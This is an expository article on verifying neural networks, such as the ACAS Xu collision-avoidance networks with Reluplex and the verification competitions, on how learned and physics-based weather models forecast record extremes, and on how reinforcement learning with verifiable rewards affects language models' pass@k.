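The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers removed grid points where the values change smoothly, which made the table 180 times smaller. That left 120 million points with five values each, or 600 million numbers, which take up over 2 gigabytes. To fit on certified aircraft computers of the time, the table had to be smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

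Julian and colleagues tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 megabytes changed more than 6% of the advisories. A neural network took only 2.4 megabytes, but when they trained it on squared error, it kept only 72 to 74% of the table's turn advisories. The best two advisories often have nearly equal costs, so a small error can reverse their order. They then added a penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better, which raised the figure to between 90 and 94%.

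In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smoothness, which removes the table's abrupt steps between grid points. The student that could represent only straight lines improved on its teacher for a similar reason.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the developers then replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Researchers are still studying other ways to shrink the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes representing it with diagrams of yes-or-no tests, in which identical parts need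 to be stored only once.

The networks sometimes disagree with the table, so a property established for the table may not hold for them. The developers of ACAS X had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault at an untested input.

### How to verify a network

Each hidden unit in these networks is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs. The unit is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we know which units are active, the whole network is a linear function, and we can answer questions about it with standard methods for linear inequalities. Verification uses this in four steps.

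1. A person states a property over a region of inputs, such as "if the intruder is within these distances and angles, the network never reports clear of conflict".
2. The verifier looks for a violation, meaning an input in the region for which the property is false.
3. It calculates bounds on each unit. If a unit could be either active or inactive, the verifier can split the problem into those two cases.
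4. If no case contains a violation, the property is proved. If one does, the verifier returns the input, and anyone can check it by running the network.

Katz and colleagues use an example network with one input x, two units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and output h₁ + h₂. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit is at most 1, which shows only that the output is at most 2. So we split on h₁. If h₁ is active, x is positive, h₂ must be 0, and the output is x, which is at most 1. If h₁ is inactive, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. This proves the property, and the split on h₁ also determined the state of h₂. If the limit were 0.5, the active case would contain a violation, such as x = 0.8.

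The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, so splitting on all of them would give 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex program avoids most of these cases. It starts with values that may violate some of the max(0, z) rules, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repeated repairs. Splitting on about 10% of the units often determined the rest.

Katz and colleagues also built networks that encode arbitrary logic puzzles to prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. But a network of fixed size is easier to verify than an ordinary program in one respect. A method that splits on every unit always finishes, whereas Turing's result on programs that may never stop rules out any method that always finishes for arbitrary software.

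### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Four of them, each concerning one network, held. The results for the other six were as follows.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the highest cost | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 |
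| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Slower intruder directly ahead, flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The last violation was a real fault. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations in the second row were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The property as written was therefore wrong, or at least stricter than necessary.

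The proofs cover only the regions that people specified. In the third row, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the aircraft approach each other at 1,900 feet per second or more. They are less than a second from meeting, so a turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly help. The property is a useful check that the network behaves consistently, but it doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues say their safeguards against rounding errors don't fully guarantee its answers.

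### The verification competitions

Researchers now compare verifiers in a yearly competition. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 tools and 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

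The best tools now solve the ACAS Xu problems easily. In a 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 and found violations in 47. These combinations included the strong-turn property on which Reluplex had run out of time. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition.

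The problems ranged from networks with a few hundred weights to an image classifier with 138 million, while today's language models have billions. One set used two vision transformers, which its designers limited to two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights because transformers are harder to verify.

Proven robustness is also well below measured robustness. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel value can change by up to 8 steps, the best networks are still about 75% accurate under known attacks. One set of competition problems used two networks that researchers had trained to make robustness easier to prove. The better one had a proven accuracy of about 35% under the same changes, and it classified only 57% of unaltered pictures correctly. The verifier ran out of time on just over 1% of the pictures, so a lack of computing explains little of this gap.

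A verifier is a program and may be wrong. The competition's organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, one from the winner, and none from the second-placed tool, which two researchers had built in two months with Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Certifying a system from examples

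Verifiers like these read the weights. People who can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs are in a much weaker position, as Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) show in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. For a target function and a class of systems that might be computing it, a certificate is a set of inputs with correct outputs such that any system in the class that gets them all right must match the target on every input.

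Adding one gate to the circuits in the class can make every certificate very large. In any circuit of threshold gates with a depth of at least two, any t of the n input bits have 2ᵗ possible patterns. For each pattern, someone could add a gate that detects it and forces a fixed output, making a faulty circuit that is wrong on at least some inputs with that pattern and correct on all other inputs. Each example contains only one of the patterns, so it can expose at most one of these faulty circuits, and a certificate needs at least 2ᵗ examples to rule them all out. When t equals n, the certificate has to include every possible input.

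For transformers, the same argument needs one extra attention head and six extra numbers at each position. It assumes a simplified form of attention, in which a head averages over only the positions with the highest score.

A certificate of manageable size can guarantee that at most 1% of answers are wrong, but with 37 input bits, 1% is over a billion inputs. If the certificate must limit the number of errors to one that grows only polynomially with the input length, it again needs exponentially many examples.

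The theorem applies equally to trained and hand-built circuits. It is also pessimistic, because a certificate has to rule out every possible faulty circuit, and training may rarely produce most of them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore also trained transformers on examples, 150 at each of three sizes, to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. Every model had passed checks on thousands of pairs of numbers, including all sums that were wrong in a single bit.

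| Length of each number | Models with errors on new pairs | Median errors in those models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models failed on the same test input. Ten well-chosen inputs would have exposed all of them, but a tester choosing at random would have needed 3,010,601 inputs, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing so.

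Most of the trained models made no errors on the test set, and the faulty ones made errors extremely rarely. This would be good enough for many uses. These inputs are also few enough that an ordinary program can check them all, which it could not do for 64-bit numbers.

### The same test for compilers

Ordinary software also has faults that years of use don't reveal. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid constructions whose meaning the language leaves open. Each program prints a number that depends on the final values of its variables. If the same program prints different numbers when compiled with two different compilers, at least one of the compilers has a bug.

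Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler faults. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. People had written all these compilers step by step, and millions of programmers relied on some of them.

One of them, CompCert, was different because Xavier Leroy and colleagues had proved most of it correct. Roughly, they proved that if a source program has a well-defined meaning, the compiled program behaves in a way that meaning allows. A proof-checking program confirmed every step. They made the proof manageable by dividing the compiler into a series of small translations and proving each one separately.

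Csmith found translation errors in CompCert, but they came from a part that the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed them, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more. Another problem came from the specification. The proof was valid for the processor as CompCert described it, but the description left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler sometimes produced an instruction that the real processor didn't have.

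### Tasks without a specification

A proof needs a written statement of correct behaviour and a structure simple enough to reason about, and CompCert and the ACAS Xu networks had both. Better verifiers and more computing power can help with more complex structures, but they can't supply the written statement, which is missing for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian.

To prove that a camera system never misses a pedestrian, we would need a precise definition of which grids of pixel values show one. Nobody has written such a definition, and one that a computer could apply would itself be a pedestrian detector. Most of the competition's image problems instead start with a picture that a person has labelled. The goal is to determine whether the network's label stays the same under small changes to the pixels. A proof of this doesn't cover the next picture, which may show a pedestrian in unfamiliar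 clothes.

Other problems in the competition use a second network that generates pictures from a few numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle ahead. The correct answer is then part of the input, and a verifier can check a range of distances at once. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so someone still has to judge whether they resemble what a camera would see.

A hand-designed detector would have the same difficulty. Its designers could prove that brightening the picture leaves its features unchanged, as with SIFT, but they couldn't prove that its final answers were correct, because they would have no definition of a pedestrian.

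## Weather forecasts: equations of physics and models trained on past weather

Researchers can use weather forecasting to compare learned systems with designed ones that rest on very good knowledge. Physicists worked out the laws that govern air, heat and water long before there were computers, whereas nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like. Researchers can check forecasts within days, and because a warming climate keeps breaking records, they can also test both kinds of system in conditions that nobody has recorded before.

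### Two ways to step the weather forward

A physics model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each one. The equations give the rate F at which these quantities are changing. The program multiplies the rates by a short interval Δt and adds the result to the current state x:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · F(x(t)).

The model then repeats this step from the new state until it reaches the time of the forecast. Suppose a wind of 10 metres per second blows along a row of cells 10 km wide. In 100 seconds the air moves 1 km, a tenth of a cell. If one cell is at 20 °C and its upwind neighbour is at 10 °C, a tenth of the first cell's air now comes from the neighbour, so its temperature becomes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 °C. Real models use more careful versions of this calculation.

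The leading physics model is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km wide, stacked in 137 layers. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes it alongside learned models. A thundercloud's updraft fits inside one cell, so HRES can't simulate it directly. Developers instead write approximate formulas for the average effect of such processes and tune the constants by hand until the results look realistic. A physics model is therefore also partly fitted to past weather, though it has far fewer tuned constants than a neural network has weights.

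A learned model replaces the equations with a network that takes the current state of the atmosphere (and in some models the previous one) and outputs the state several hours later. Each pass of Google DeepMind's GraphCast advances the forecast by six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes. At each of about a million grid points, it predicts six quantities at each of 37 heights and five more near the surface, for a total of 227 numbers. Its developers gave it no equations of motion and trained it to reduce the squared error of its predictions on weather from 1979 onwards.

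Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather known as a reanalysis. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so ECMWF ran an older version of its physics model over past decades and kept correcting it with observations. The physics model filled in much of the data between observations, just as Stockfish's hand-built evaluation probably supplied part of what its first networks learned. A learned model can still outperform that physics model because its training targets include the corrections. Most learned models also start each forecast from an estimate of current weather produced with the help of a physics model.

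### The records of 2018 and 2020

The usual scores mostly reflect average weather, which learned models forecast very well. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested these models on weather outside the range of their training data. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any value beyond these limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. For example, if a cell's hottest August reading was 36.0 °C, 36.4 °C in August 2020 was a heat record there. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can account for many records.

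The learned models were GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which a team from Shanghai developed. Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES at forecasting temperature for most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three beat it on wind. But on record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time, and the gap was largest for forecasts of the next few days.

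The learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. They underestimated the intensity of heat, cold and wind records, and forecast fewer records than occurred. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its errors on cold records hardly depended on the margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas physical laws continue to apply beyond it. One of them, Erich Fischer, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

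### Why a perfect average misses records

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast without a range of possibilities. Critics of the study replied that this alone would produce much of the pattern. If Y is tomorrow's temperature and x is the forecast, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − x)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − x)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero when x is the average of the possible outcomes. A model trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast that average.

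Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. There is a 16% chance of breaking the record. The best forecast under squared error is 38 °C, which misses every record-breaking day. If we score this forecast only on the record-breaking days among many such days, it looks poor, and it looks worse the further the temperature exceeds the record.

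| Record broken by at least | Share of all days | Average temperature on those days | Average shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 15.9% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| 1 °C | 6.7% | 41.9 °C | 3.9 °C |
| 2 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |

The shortfall grows in nearly a straight line, even though this forecaster knows the true odds and its forecasts have no cap. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) therefore points out that growing underprediction doesn't by itself show that a model can't extrapolate. Averaging over possible futures removes rare extremes, just as combining the habits of many players removed rare blunders in the chess models. But a warning service needs to see those extremes most.

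This argument explains the learned models' shortfall better than it explains HRES's lead. HRES computes one possible future instead of an average. If that future were a random draw from the bell curve in the example, it would also average 38 °C on the days when the record fell, but its mean squared error on those days would be higher than that of a forecast of the average by 4, the variance of the draw. It would correctly forecast some of the records but do worse than the learned models on the measure where HRES did better, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

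One likely advantage of HRES is that it forecasts too many heat records. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with three learned models on the weather of 2022, using the same reference data for all four. Their counts cover forecasts from one to ten days ahead. Zhang is also the lead author of the study of records.

| Model | Heat records missed | Forecast heat records that didn't occur | Heat records forecast per record observed | Wind records missed |
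|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% |

A score that covers only the days when a record was broken doesn't penalise false alarms, so a forecaster can improve it by always predicting extremes. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. With a score that also counted false alarms, the learned models did considerably better than HRES at longer lead times. That score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Over-forecasting can't explain the results in the wind column, because HRES forecast almost exactly the right number of wind records and still missed far fewer than the learned models did.

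Biegert and colleagues then measured separately how well each model's forecasts distinguish likely records from unlikely ones and how far the forecasts are systematically too high or too low. All four models were about equally good at distinguishing likely records, and most of the difference in their scores came from the systematic errors. In their earlier study of fair comparisons, they had recalibrated each model's forecasts with the same statistical method and found that GraphCast and FuXi were usually the most informative about extremes. A network can thus have learned when a record is likely even if the single number it outputs stays below the record, so judging it by that number alone underrates it.

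### Forecasts that give a range

Forecasting centres mostly avoid the problem by issuing ensembles, sets of forecasts that each describe one possible future. ECMWF makes its physics ensemble by running its model 50 times with small differences, mainly in the starting state. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 produces different members by varying quantities inside its networks at random, and its training uses a score that rewards a suitable spread. For an outcome y and two randomly chosen members X and X′, the score, where lower is better, is

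E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Suppose the temperature will be either 36 °C or 40 °C, with equal probability. An ensemble with every member at 38 °C is always off by 2 degrees and scores 2. An ensemble with half its members at 36 °C and half at 40 °C is also off by 2 degrees on average, but the second term subtracts 1, so it scores 1. The best single forecast under squared error would be 38 °C, which can't occur.

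*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested such ensembles on heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. When London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, even the physics ensemble from 12 hours earlier had no member that reached the observed temperature.

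They also used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. It penalises false alarms, which a count of misses leaves out. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics ensemble's. Its probabilities added up to about the right number of records overall, while the physics ensemble's added up to about two thirds of the number broken.

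The counts of misses make the physics ensemble look worse than it is. Wessel and colleagues also corrected the ensemble with a simple statistical formula, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The formula has six adjustable numbers for each place and lead time, which shift the average and widen or narrow the range. This reduced the share of records above every member's forecast to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. The raw ensemble's range had been too narrow, especially on the warm side, and the correction fixed much of this without changing the equations. However, the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, and its Brier score improved by only 14%. WeatherNext 2 was still ahead, but by much less than its miss rate of 9–17% and the raw ensemble's 39–45% suggest.

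Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at records broken by larger margins, using four learned ensembles and weather from 2022 on a coarser grid. They measured the margin as

d = (x − r) / s,

where x is the new value, r is the old record for that place and month, and s is the standard deviation of the month's highest value from year to year. If s is 1.5 °C, a record broken by 3 °C has a depth of 2. They scored the part of each forecast that lay beyond a chosen depth, and they included all the days on which no record fell.

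For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage over the physics ensemble grew with depth. In two-day forecasts, they scored 18 to 34% better at the old record and 55 to 62% better at a depth of 2. For wind, three of the four learned ensembles scored 16 to 19% better in two-day forecasts at the old record. But in ten-day forecasts at a depth of 2, only one of those three, ArchesWeatherGen, still scored better, and the other two scored about 5% worse. The fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, scored worse than the physics ensemble for wind throughout.

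The heat result is weaker than it sounds. Only 28 cases in the year reached a depth of 2, and some of them may belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so a model could do better mainly by avoiding false alarms. At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in forecasts made two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the whole forecast only where a record had fallen, WeatherNext 2 was 3% worse than the physics ensemble, and at a depth of 2 it was 18% worse. Those last two figures are based on cases selected by their outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to them. For cold, however, much of the gain came from records that did occur. At a depth of 2, WeatherNext 2's average loss on those cases was about half that of the physics ensemble.

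### How the reference data can reverse a ranking

All these scores compare a forecast with an estimate of the truth, because nobody measures the temperature of every grid cell. ERA5 is one such estimate. Another is HRES-fc0, the state from which HRES starts its forecasts. It comes from a newer version of the physics model with smaller cells. The two often disagree, especially in mountains and along coasts. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

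A small difference between the reference datasets can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a mountain grid cell is at 30 °C in ERA5 and 32 °C in HRES-fc0. A model that learned from ERA5 forecasts 30.5 °C, and HRES forecasts 31.5 °C. Measured against ERA5, the learned model is off by 0.5 degrees and HRES by 1.5. Measured against HRES-fc0, the learned model is off by 1.5 degrees and HRES by 0.5.

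Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. This common practice gives each model the reference closest to its own tendencies, but it also gives the models different targets. They also compared HRES with learned models that start from operational data, using HRES-fc0 for both, and HRES still did better. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 at a lead time of two days, the temperature result depended on the reference. All three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on ERA5's heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference for every model, but HRES had the smallest errors when the reference was HRES-fc0. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference, so that part of the original finding seems more robust.

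The ensembles show the same effect. WeatherNext 2 was trained further on HRES-fc0, and it loses much of its lead when ERA5 is the reference. An older version of GenCast that learned only from ERA5 clearly beats the physics ensemble against ERA5 but does worst against HRES-fc0. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. Of the records there, 50 to 52% were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics ensemble. The learned models still do better, but by a smaller margin. Both kinds of ensemble miss most records at individual stations, presumably in part because one thermometer can get hotter than the average of the large grid cell around it.

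### Local records and familiar weather

Even if learned models reliably forecast local records better than physics models, that wouldn't prove they can extrapolate. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be normal in Madrid, and a global model has learned from both. For example, the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 brought up to 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square around the city, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm. ECMWF's physics model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

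Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a learned model could do this. It could extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai, as an adding network must do to handle sums longer than any it has seen. Or it could apply what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. Translocation seems more likely. They searched the training data and found many storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with the same mechanism and at least as much rain. The wind and humidity over Dubai were each within their local ranges, and only the combination was new there. Further training on altered data also supported translocation, and they found no evidence of extrapolation. However, they could not run the decisive test, removing all similar storms from the data and retraining GraphCast from scratch, because it would take too much computing.

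### Removing the strongest cyclones

The same group had already run that kind of test on tropical cyclones with FourCastNet, a model that needs less computing power. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed every training sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a control version that kept these storms but lost the same amount of other data, chosen at random. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023.

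The version trained on all the data and the control version both forecast the cyclones fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures down to about 980 hectopascals and hardly any lower, whereas Category 5 storms go below 970. When it started from a cyclone stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. It forecast cyclone tracks and ordinary global weather about as well as the other versions, so average scores would not have revealed the problem.

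All the versions had the same architecture and training objective and differed only in the storms in their training data, so squared error can't explain this failure. The experiment is the clearest evidence in the debate that training data can limit how extreme a model's forecasts are. The training data still contained plenty of low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, but these didn't help, probably because they draw their energy from different processes and have a different pattern of winds.

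Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model on data that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. In the missing basin, these did much better than the version that had seen no strong cyclones. They forecast that every tested storm would intensify, in many cases with pressure falling well below 970 hectopascals. But the version trained without strong Western Pacific storms matched the fully trained one on only 3 of 13 cyclones there. The model can evidently apply what it learned in one ocean to another, even though its input includes location. Similarly, *Tianmu-TC* (2026) describes a cyclone model trained only on the Western North Pacific and reports useful forecasts in five other basins.

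The experiment covers one fairly old model that gives single forecasts, so a newer ensemble might not fail in the same way. But newer ensembles still have trouble predicting the strength of cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted location better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak and further from the reference than the physics ensemble's. The winds in ERA5 are also too weak, and FGN's range of intensities stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on HRES-fc0. Part of the error may therefore come from the training data rather than from difficulty with rare events.

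Better data may fix this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as the usual reconstructions of past weather. Its developers report that it forecasts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics model with a far finer grid. If this holds up, a model trained on accurate examples needs neither a fine grid nor explicit equations to forecast how strong a cyclone will get.

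### Combining physics and learning

Sun and colleagues also checked whether FourCastNet's cyclones obeyed a basic balance of forces. At a distance r from the centre of a cyclone, and above the layer of air that friction with the surface slows down, the wind speed V approximately satisfies

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, with g for gravity and Z for the height of a surface of equal pressure. The right side combines the centrifugal effect with the effect of the Earth's rotation, f. Cyclones in ERA5 satisfy the equation, but the forecast cyclones did not within about 200 km of the centre. This was also true of the fully trained version, which could still forecast strong storms. A network can therefore predict a cyclone's strength without having learned this physical balance, and violating the balance doesn't by itself explain why the other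 version failed.

A hybrid model keeps equations of this kind and learns the rest. The best-known is NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024. It computes the large-scale motion of the air from physics, and a network N with weights w replaces the hand-tuned formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · [F(x(t)) + N(x(t), w)].

The training program runs a forecast over many steps, compares it with ERA5, and works backwards through both the equations and the network to adjust w. So the network learns corrections that suit the whole forecast, whereas developers of ordinary physics models usually tune each formula knowing much less about how it will interact with the others.

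Zhang and colleagues suggest that hybrids could combine the efficiency of learned models with the ability of physics-based models to extrapolate. Little direct evidence exists so far on how hybrids handle record-breaking weather. Wessel and colleagues could test NeuralGCM only separately, on temperatures higher in the atmosphere, because its grid is coarse and it doesn't forecast temperature near the ground. Its developers reported that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. This makes sense because, although the equations of motion hold in a warmer world, the network has learned how clouds behave only from the climate of recent decades.

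Physics can also contribute through the training data. Climate models can simulate any number of plausible extremes that nobody has yet observed, and Zhang and colleagues propose adding some of these to the historical record. Qiang Sun, first author on the cyclone and Dubai studies, has proposed a feedback loop between learned and physics models to improve forecasts of rare events (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The cyclone experiment suggests that simulated extremes would help, since FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms far better when its training data included strong storms. But the simulated storms would have to be realistic, because a model trained on cyclones whose winds are too weak, as they are in ERA5, will probably forecast winds that are too weak.

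## Reinforcement learning on language models: new abilities or better use of old ones

Language models first learn from text that people wrote. Most leading models then go through further training in which they write their own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. The models that solved open mathematical problems had all been trained this way, so their results don't show how much came from human text alone. Other researchers have compared smaller models before and after this further training to see whether it adds new abilities or makes a model use its old ones more often.

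### The training loop

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or from a model that has also been trained to imitate some worked solutions. The training program then repeats four steps.

1. It picks a question whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a programming task with tests.
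2. The model writes a group of answers, often eight, each with its own chain of thought. The answers differ because the program samples them at random.
3. A checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable.

Most of these studies use a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage,

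Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. A faulty step in an answer that happens to end correctly therefore becomes more likely too.

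Unlike AlphaZero's training, reinforcement learning on language models usually has no search to improve on the model's guesses, so the model can learn only from solutions it already manages to write.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average, and every advantage is 0 as well. The question then gives the model no information about which attempt was better. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove this and calculate how often a group of G independent answers contains both successes and failures. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance is

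1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

With groups of eight, this is about 99% when p is 50%, 8% when p is 1%, and 0.08% when p is 0.01%. A question the model always fails contributes nothing to training until the model happens to solve it, though the model may still get better at it because training on easier questions changes the same weights.

### Counting attempts

A model's first answer is a poor guide to everything it could produce, so researchers also measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with independent attempts,

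pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If training raises its success rate to 50%, pass@1 becomes 50 times as high. That is a large gain for someone who wants one good answer, but the model may be writing the same solution as before.

Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. This can happen on a two-problem test if the model gets much better at one problem but stops solving the other.

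| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is ahead for up to ten attempts. From the eleventh, the base model is ahead, because it still sometimes solves B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, before and after reward training. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems about pictures. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version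 when each had 128 attempts per problem (k = 128).

In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Part of the fall came from the trained model's answers becoming more alike. When they raised its sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The six reward-training algorithms they tried gave similar results. On new problems of the same kind, the trained models' pass@1 remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, so none of the algorithms came close to making the model reliably solve in one attempt every problem the base model could solve in 256.

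Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Besides the curves, they cite the fact that the problems a trained model solved were nearly a subset of those its base model solved. They also measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's answers, using perplexity:

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ)).

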